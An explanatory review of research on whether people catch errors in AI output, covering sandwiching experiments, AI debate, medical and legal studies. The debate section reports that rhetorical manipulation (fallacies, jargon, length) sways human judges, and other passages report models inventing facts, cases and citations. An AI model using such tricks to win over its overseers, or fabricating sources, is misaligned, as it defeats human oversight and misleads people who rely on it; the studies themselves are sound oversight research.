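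Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy was not reliably higher (73%, against 69% without the arguments). Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate confidence ratings. They seem to have trusted the model less in general, which is a disadvantage when it is right three times out of four.

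The second study let people use the internet and gave them much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in Britain at least $840 each to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each possible answer was, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and adjusted their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

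The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who believed everything GPT-4 wrote. The list may have failed because its questions were poor. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The freelancers' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. After their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong and their confidence should have fallen. This also happened in the second wave of the study, when they earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Their research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

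Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and finding support for any of them may make the conclusion seem more reliable. For example, the daughter might look up whether ibuprofen relieves knee pain, find that it does, and trust the chatbot more, although the danger is elsewhere in the answer.

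Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their individual scores varied much more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two got 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have moved everyone's scores closer to its own 75%, which would help weak researchers but hurt strong ones. This is only a hypothesis worth testing, because the group without AI answers had just ten people, who were not assigned to it at random.

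A few participants had professional experience in medicine or law, but this did not predict their scores. We can learn little about domain experts from this, because the analysis combined all four subjects. Including the questions on surgery and Lojban could easily hide a lawyer's advantage on contracts.

### Debate before a human judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than the judge. It is one of several ways to have AI help a human rater, and its appeal is that the rater doesn't have to find the fault herself. If the daughter were the judge, a rival system that wins by exposing flaws would have a strong incentive to mention warfarin. She would then only have to look up whether ibuprofen is dangerous with it.

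The debate proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training AI systems to win debates will also train them to be honest. If judges instead reward confidence or length, the same training will teach the systems to exploit those preferences.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, report experiments in which human judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy". In consultancy, the judge hears a single adviser argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and were less accurate as a result.

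Recchia and colleagues object that this comparison is too easy for debate. If the adviser is wrong half the time, a judge who always believes it scores only 50%. A real model usually gives the answer it favours, so a trusting judge does as well as the model. They call this second setup "open consultancy", and know of no published test in which any oversight method beat it with human judges and a modern frontier model. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall, but did help when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern among people who read arguments for both answers.

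In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had two language models argue over who was guilty, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six speeches. The judges had not read the stories, so they knew the case only through the debaters, who were told not to invent evidence.

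The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to add one of four kinds of manipulation. The new speeches built on information introduced early, contained logical fallacies, used professional-sounding jargon, or made the argument at greater length. The manipulated side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right. With the four original debates, there were 68 in total. The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific to judge one debate each and analysed the verdicts of 369, after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast.

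The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judges were therefore about 17 points more likely to believe a debater who used a manipulation than the same debater when the opponent used it. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone, so it is unclear which trick matters most. The estimate for length is also ambiguous because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which could reasonably persuade a judge.

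Judges sided with the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker accused the real culprit and 59% of the time when that speaker accused an innocent suspect. They were therefore right only 41% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke second. Which side was right seems to have made very little difference to their verdicts. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so these percentages compare two stories with two others, which may have differed in difficulty. The researchers had also made all four cases hard by having the wrong side accuse the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious.

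A supporter of debate could object that the opponents never got to respond to the tricks. When Liu and colleagues added a manipulation to one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so no debater could point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as an opponent is supposed to do. The study also had no condition without a debate, and the same tricks might sway people even more when nobody argues the other side.

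The researchers also kept only manipulations that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. This selection makes the effect larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce. But training debaters to win would also select for whatever moves judges, so these manipulations may fairly represent what training would find.

Liu and colleagues do not consider debate hopeless. Borrowing from courts and debating competitions, they suggest that judges go through the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but they have not tested this. The evidence so far supports debate over a single adviser who is wrong half the time, but it does not show whether debate helps people supervise a model that is usually right.

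### What lay overseers caught and missed

**Contradictions** were the errors lay people could find with the least knowledge. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer, so the participant deserves little credit. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

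One participant's method worked nearly as well when the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate that person's long conversations on other questions, which raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. They think the length gave the model room to reconsider, much as a person might do better after thinking for longer. This kind of questioning helps with a careless or inconsistent model, but it would not expose one that is consistently mistaken or lies competently.

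People could also judge **claims that they could check against a text**. The participants who had five minutes for a story asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searched the story to see whether the quotation was real. Even a paraphrase often contained a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. They had more trouble when a question called for interpretation, because the model tended to invent details and there was no single sentence to check.

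Something similar may have happened in the detective debates, where judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But the judges chose what to focus on, so this doesn't prove that directing others to the physical evidence would make them more accurate.

People could also judge the model by its mistakes on things they happened to know. In the first sandwiching experiment, participants learned to trust the model's facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. When they corrected an error, the model usually accepted the correction, but it sometimes accepted wrong corrections too.

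Lay people did badly when **a model made a specialised false claim and repeated it consistently**. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant was asked which groups did the most work in a 1939 experiment on leadership. The participant followed good practice by resetting the conversation and testing the options separately, but the model favoured groups with democratic leaders each time, and the participant chose that answer. The correct answer was groups with authoritarian leaders. Web access did not solve this problem in the GPQA study or the study of freelancers, and the freelancers often became more confident in the wrong answer.

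Most people also missed **manipulative presentation**, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Only 30% of the people who judged a manipulated debate identified the biased side, and 11% named the kind of bias. Of those who identified the biased side, 48% had believed that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. But people answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

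None of these experiments tested whether lay people notice an omission. Every participant chose between answers on a screen, one of which was always right, whereas the daughter has no list of answers to choose from.

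## Patients and clinicians checking medical output

Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home usually gets one answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well people make that decision. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers used these ratings to pick 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, and added 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors.

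In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them, and imagined that they had asked the questions themselves. The last three rows give average ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
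| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.5. They rejected 19% of the doctors' answers, a higher rate than for either kind of AI answer.

The lay raters may have been judging how easy the answers were to read. They said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, which were often hurried and full of typing errors. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is to drain it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who has never heard of the condition has no reason to prefer the doctor's answer, and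 GPT-3's sounds suitably cautious.

The physicians' ratings are a weak point in this study. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues later had physicians grade AI and HealthTap answers side by side, those who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate, while those who didn't know it rated the two about equally. Some of the 30 low-accuracy answers may therefore have been acceptable, and readers may have been right to accept them.

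GPT-3 also dates from 2020, and current chatbots make far fewer medical errors. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because these still sometimes invent things. That seems plausible for the readers' part, since readers don't gain medical knowledge when a model improves. But people now see bad answers less often, and this experiment can't show whether that makes them more or less alert to the remaining ones.

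### Does seniority help?

A clinician can compare the answer with what they already know, but clinicians differ a great deal in what they know about any one question. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, collected 70 consecutive questions that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023. More than half concerned drugs that may be dangerous together, like ibuprofen and warfarin. Three doctors read the centre's answer and one from ChatGPT 3.5, and recorded whether they had detected any false information in each:

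| Doctor | Years of experience | Chatbot answers flagged | Centre's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident in internal medicine and clinical toxicology | 1 | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Resident in internal medicine | 4 | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology | 23 | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

Krichevsky and colleagues say that the flags reflected the doctors' expertise, as expected. The specialist did flag the most answers, but the first-year toxicology resident flagged nine more than the doctor with four years of experience in general internal medicine. Toxicology is closer to the subject of these questions, so specialty may have mattered more than three extra years of practice. The resident may instead just have been stricter, and with only one doctor at each level, we can't tell which explanation is right.

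It is also unclear how many flags were right, because nobody independently established which answers contained errors. The specialist also flagged more of the centre's answers than any other rater did, although a senior physician had approved all of them. He may have found mistakes that the centre's doctors had missed, or he may have had a lower threshold for calling something false.

The three doctors often disagreed. Krichevsky and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

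α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For factual errors it was 0.486, so the doctors disagreed about half as often as they would have by flagging answers at random. The researchers treat anything below 0.667 as insufficient. The totals imply that the specialist flagged at least 16 chatbot answers that the fourth-year resident did not. The study is therefore good evidence that it matters which doctor checks an answer, but it gives little support for choosing the senior one.

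The doctors agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better. They preferred the centre's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, with an alpha of 0.943. But they often disagreed about what was wrong, and a developer who asked them only for preferences would get very consistent data that didn't show this disagreement.

But the doctors also identified the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of the 70 cases, although the researchers had removed giveaways such as "I am an artificial intelligence". A dislike of AI answers could therefore have contributed to their agreement. All three had also co-written the study. Shekar and colleagues' lay readers guessed the source correctly only about half the time. Medical training may not explain the difference, because the chatbot's answers in Hannover were typically more than twice as long as the centre's, whereas the AI and doctors' answers from HealthTap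 were of similar length. The doctors in Hannover also saw the two answers together.

A Korean study offers slight evidence that experience helps physicians catch fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases from scratch, take an hour's break, and then redo the same cases by editing drafts from a language model. An audit of the drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced did not. If experience made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the only physician to miss it was the least experienced.

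Mammography provides better evidence. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions gave a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build up trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

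| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups showed *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Experience reduced the bias, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the machine's suggestion was wrong.

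When the suggestion was right, the groups did about equally well. A hospital that trialled the product while it was working properly would conclude that its most junior radiologists could do the job. However, the inexperienced group might have scored much lower than 80% without the correct suggestions, so the experiment can't fully separate the ability to resist bad advice from the ability to read mammograms.

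### Additions, substitutions and omissions

Some errors are much harder for clinicians to catch than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 children at a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff either assembled the document from standard templates or checked and signed a draft written by a language model. The final analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

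The drafts contained 22 additions that the child's record didn't support, and clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). The model also spelled out abbreviations wrongly 22 times, and clinicians corrected only 6 of these errors (27%). If the errors were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They may not have been independent, because the model could have got the same abbreviation wrong in several drafts.

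A wrongly expanded abbreviation is a substitution. For example, a draft might expand a doctor's "MS" to multiple sclerosis when she meant mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. This error is harder to notice than an addition because the diagnosis is in its usual place with the right initials, and the doctor already knows what she meant. If the draft instead adds a splint to the notes for a child she has just treated for a cough, she will probably wonder why it is there.

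Another possible explanation is that clinicians noticed some of the wrong expansions but didn't think they were worth fixing. Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential. But an error that is harmless to the doctor who wrote the abbreviation may mislead a doctor at another hospital who sees only the expansion.

Omissions are common too. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on summarising 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of the summaries, 10% contained inaccurate information, 42% contained invented information and 47% omitted relevant information. Most of the errors were minor. The average harm score was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, and only three errors reached 4, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

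Additions and substitutions appear in the draft, but to find an omission, a doctor has to work out from memory or the patient's record what the draft should contain, which takes time. The drug information centre in Hannover typically needed 30 to 120 minutes to answer a question, and a reviewer might need nearly as long to be sure that an AI answer had left nothing out. The emergency physicians in Korea spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-drafted note.

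Those physicians' own notes suggest that a domain expert's idea of a complete document may also have gaps. The audit found six drafts that omitted something. Song and colleagues checked the 36 notes that the six physicians had written from scratch for the same cases, and 21 of them lacked the same item as the draft. They infer that the missing details mattered little, which may well be true. But the result would be the same if the model and the physicians tended to omit the same important details, and a physician who leaves something out of her own note is unlikely to notice when a draft leaves it out. The researchers did not check the edited drafts for these omissions, so they did not measure how often the physicians corrected them.

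Indirect evidence suggests that they seldom did. Three other emergency physicians graded all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been written. After editing, the score for completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23, while conciseness rose from 3.98 to 4.23, so the physicians who edited the drafts seem to have cut more than they added. The drop in completeness is small, though, and no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the first grading of each case.

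Specialists who write their own answers also leave things out. In the Hannover study, one investigator chose the three most clinically relevant errors in the centre's answers, and another did the same for ChatGPT's. All three of the centre's errors were omissions. One answer didn't mention that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding when a patient is also taking tinzaparin, a blood thinner. ChatGPT left out nearly the same warning in its advice on ibuprofen and warfarin. Another of the centre's answers didn't mention that the blood-pressure drug moxonidine can cause depression, and the third didn't mention that taking ramipril with potassium can raise potassium levels too far.

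ChatGPT's three errors were false statements. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring a group of newer blood thinners with a test that works only for older ones such as warfarin. A pharmacist would see at once that insulin is not a painkiller. Both the person who drafted the centre's answer and the senior physician who approved it had missed the omissions. The contrast is suggestive at best, because it rests on only six errors, chosen subjectively by two different people.

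Senior doctors in Britain have warned that AI-written discharge summaries could lose clinically relevant information, according to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026), a report on a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital. In a study of 1,294 hospital stays described by Imperial College London, 12 doctors who did not know the source of each summary would have signed off 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. This is good evidence that doctors like the AI summaries, but the approval rate could be high either because the summaries had few omissions or because the doctors failed to notice many of them.

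### Correcting drafts under everyday conditions

Many American clinics now use AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, and a physician is supposed to correct each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this task with 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

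The 20 physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, Epocrates reports, and 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Only one sent no replies containing errors, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, and 80% thought they reduced mental effort.

If 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each error and only seven to nine sent the draft untouched, roughly four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have recorded these drafts as successes.

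Clinicians edit for many reasons besides accuracy. In the interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, a study of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, clinicians described removing informal wording and trimming overlong text. One said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". They also correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found frequent changes to names, doses and test details, all of which a clinician can check one at a time. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but most of the wrong abbreviations remained.

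Biro and colleagues' simulation may overstate how many errors reach patients, because doctors in real clinics often don't use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in a New York health system for almost a year and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in other pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use. However, the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave the professionals a lot of extra text to read. As drafts improve, doctors will probably use more of them and read each one less carefully.

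### When a reliable system begins to fail

A doctor may have good reason to trust a system after months of use, but the system can still break. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. They asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

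The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had scripted its advice. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice, so their own judgement made the results worse. In the last block all the advice was wrong, and they followed it 42% of the time. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

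Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to stop people from relying on the machine. It did not help, as these participants scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers were as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and more accurate than their final answers in every block after the first. They must therefore have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The mismatched pictures can't explain this, because they were already on the screen when the participants gave their initial answers.

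Inattention doesn't explain it well either, since everyone in this group had listened and made a judgment. Schlicker and colleagues point instead to falling confidence, because these participants became less sure of their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers got no worse. Seeing the machine disagree seems to have made them doubt themselves more than they doubted the machine.

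When a doctor is told that a system is 96% accurate and disagrees with it about a single recording, it is usually sensible for her to defer to it. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the machine's. Only the machine is right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. If the 96% figure is correct, the machine is therefore right in about six out of seven disagreements.

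The doctor's mistake is to treat each disagreement separately. She should expect to disagree with a working system on about two recordings in ten, and with a system that is always wrong on about eight. Someone who kept count would probably become suspicious within ten recordings of such a failure, without needing to know who was right about any of them. This skill has more to do with machine learning than with cardiology. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to keep count than a doctor with a patient in front of her, because they can use monitoring tools to follow a system's outputs across many patients.

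Experience made no difference in this study, whereas it helped the radiologists considerably. Schlicker and colleagues had only 11 experienced doctors, from several specialties, so they could easily have missed a benefit. Most of the participants were not heart specialists, and on average they rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5. Long experience in another specialty, such as anaesthesia, may not help a doctor much in judging an AI's interpretation of a heart murmur.

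### What the patient can add

None of these studies compared patients and clinicians on the same answers under the same conditions. The doctors in Hannover flagged between a third and just over half of ChatGPT's answers, while the lay readers rejected only 13% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers. But the questions were different, and the doctors had a second answer for comparison and were explicitly told to report false information. Medical knowledge probably still explains most of the difference. A layperson who reads that Actrapid is a painkiller, or that tazobactam will make a patient drowsy, has no reason to doubt it. Clinicians are also more likely to notice that a warning is missing, although the centre's own omissions show that even specialists don't always notice.

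Patients know things that clinicians have to ask about or look up. The patient in the Korean case would have known that nobody had put a splint on them, even when the least experienced physician signed the note. A parent may not know what an abbreviation means, but would be startled to read that their child has multiple sclerosis. In Kornblith and colleagues' study, the omissions were concentrated in the physical examination findings and the history of the present complaint. A patient can't judge whether the examination findings are complete, but may notice if half of their own history is missing.

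These are inferences, because none of the studies asked patients to check documents about themselves. The readers in Shekar and colleagues' study only imagined being the patient, so they had nothing of their own to compare with the answer. The paediatric trial followed up with the families, but it measured whether their understanding matched the record, and found no difference between AI drafts and ordinary documents. A parent who believed a wrong statement in the record would presumably have counted as understanding it.

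The patient's knowledge matters most when it never reached the AI system. If the daughter had not mentioned that her mother takes warfarin, a pharmacist who read the chatbot's answer would have found the overdose but could not have known about the interaction without asking what else the mother takes. A physician may notice that the AI system should have asked a question, but only the patient can answer it. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors to compare AI-drafted replies with what physicians would write, and found that the drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions.

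## Lawyers and lay readers checking legal output

Unlike a discharge note, which rarely gives sources for its statements, a legal brief cites a case or statute for nearly every point, so anyone who doubts the brief can look them up. How much this helps them catch an AI system's error depends on the kind of error.

Suppose a tenant in El Paso, Texas, asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The chatbot says no and cites a case. The case may be *invented*, which she can discover without legal training by searching a database of court decisions. Or the case may be real but *misdescribed*, for example because the court sided with the landlord. To catch that, she has to read the decision and distinguish what the court held from what the losing side argued. The chatbot may also describe a real case correctly but *misapply* it. The ABA Journal mentions case law that applies in San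 Antonio but not in El Paso. The tenant could read such a decision in full without realising that it doesn't help her, so she would need someone who knows how the Texas court system is organised.

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, makes similar distinctions. A free lookup tool finds fake citations, and a careful read finds misstated cases. A citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision, finds cases that are no longer good law. But noticing that a brief concedes a point unnecessarily or drops a strong argument requires a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

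Access to documents matters even for a skilled checker. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and had AI models look for them. Their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gives these catch rates for GPT-5 when it could search legal databases and the web:

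| Planted error | What the checker needs | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | An index of cases | 100% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | An index of cases | 97% |
| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the decision | 83% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text, and the ability to interpret it | 84% |
| The page number is wrong | The text with its official page numbers | 18% |

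The paper itself gives higher figures for quotations (95%) and page numbers (53%). It attributes the low score for page numbers to free databases, which often omit them. The paper reports that GPT-5 had an overall catch rate of 84%. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 55%, which implies that about six in ten flags were false alarms. However, the model also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had left in the original briefs, such as a reference to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

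### An audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling to lawyers in spring 2024. Each tool retrieves documents from a legal database and uses a language model to write an answer from them. The companies had advertised this as a remedy for *hallucinations* (false or invented AI output).

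The researchers put 202 questions to each tool. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to guard against choosing ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

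One of three legally trained coders then read each answer and judged whether it was correct and, if so, whether the cited sources supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims. A fourth coder, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 answers and chose the same label for 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. This is good agreement for such a task, but legally trained readers with written definitions and no deadline still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

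| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all answers** | | | |
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| **Share of hallucinated answers with each cause** | | | |
| The tool missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread a source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
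| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Ask Practical Law AI had as low a hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two tools. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions that depended on place or date, but hallucinations occurred on every type of question.

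Most of the published examples involve real cases. Lexis+ AI said that sleeping on state-owned land in Missouri was a misdemeanour and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that had struck the law down. The citation would pass a database lookup. A reader who opened the decision would find the law described there, but would have to read on to learn that the court had struck it down.

Some errors were much easier to catch. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law. A law student would know that this is impossible without having to open either case. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, which many people with no legal training could have caught from the news. A citator could not have caught this error, because the case that Lexis+ AI cited was still good law, and the outdated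 standard came from an older case discussed in it.

A correct label can become outdated when the law changes. Ask Practical Law AI gave the answer that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The researchers counted this as a hallucination because the federal appeals court there had ruled the relevant ban unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024.

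The audit measured how often the tools were wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often a practising lawyer would notice. Its coders knew what the questions were designed to test and were looking for errors, whereas a lawyer uses such a tool to avoid reading everything.

The 2024 rates are out of date, and there appears to be no comparable public audit of the products lawyers use in 2026. The nearest is *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which examined eight systems built for research, using models up to GPT-5, on questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer hallucinations than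 those written from a citizen's or civil officer's. If this holds for real users, the people least able to catch legal errors also receive more of them.

### Which advice lay people would act on

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how British lay people respond to legal advice from lawyers and from GPT-4o. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on questions from Reddit, and got a short answer to each from a specialist lawyer and from the model. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers by lawyers and nine by the model, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. Half the participants knew whether each answer came from a lawyer or the model.

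People who didn't know the source of the advice gave the model's an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who did know rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. A second experiment, with 78 new people who didn't know the source, found a smaller gap in the model's favor (7.08 against 6.82).

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to have come from a lawyer or the model. Given one answer of each kind, they would rank the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a *d′* of only about 0.3.

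These results don't measure error detection, because nobody asked the participants to find mistakes, and Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether either kind of advice was accurate. Preferring the model's advice would be reasonable if that advice were better. Readability doesn't explain the preference as easily as it might for the medical answers on HealthTap, because the model's legal answers were shorter but scored as harder to read. The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

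One published example shows why a lay reader could miss a model's legal error. A man wrote that his father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted this title and explained the offence of obstruction that the section supposedly creates. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking traffic orders for particular roads. The man had supplied the wrong title himself, so seeing it repeated would probably have reassured him.

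### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because opposing lawyers and judges can check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They said that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

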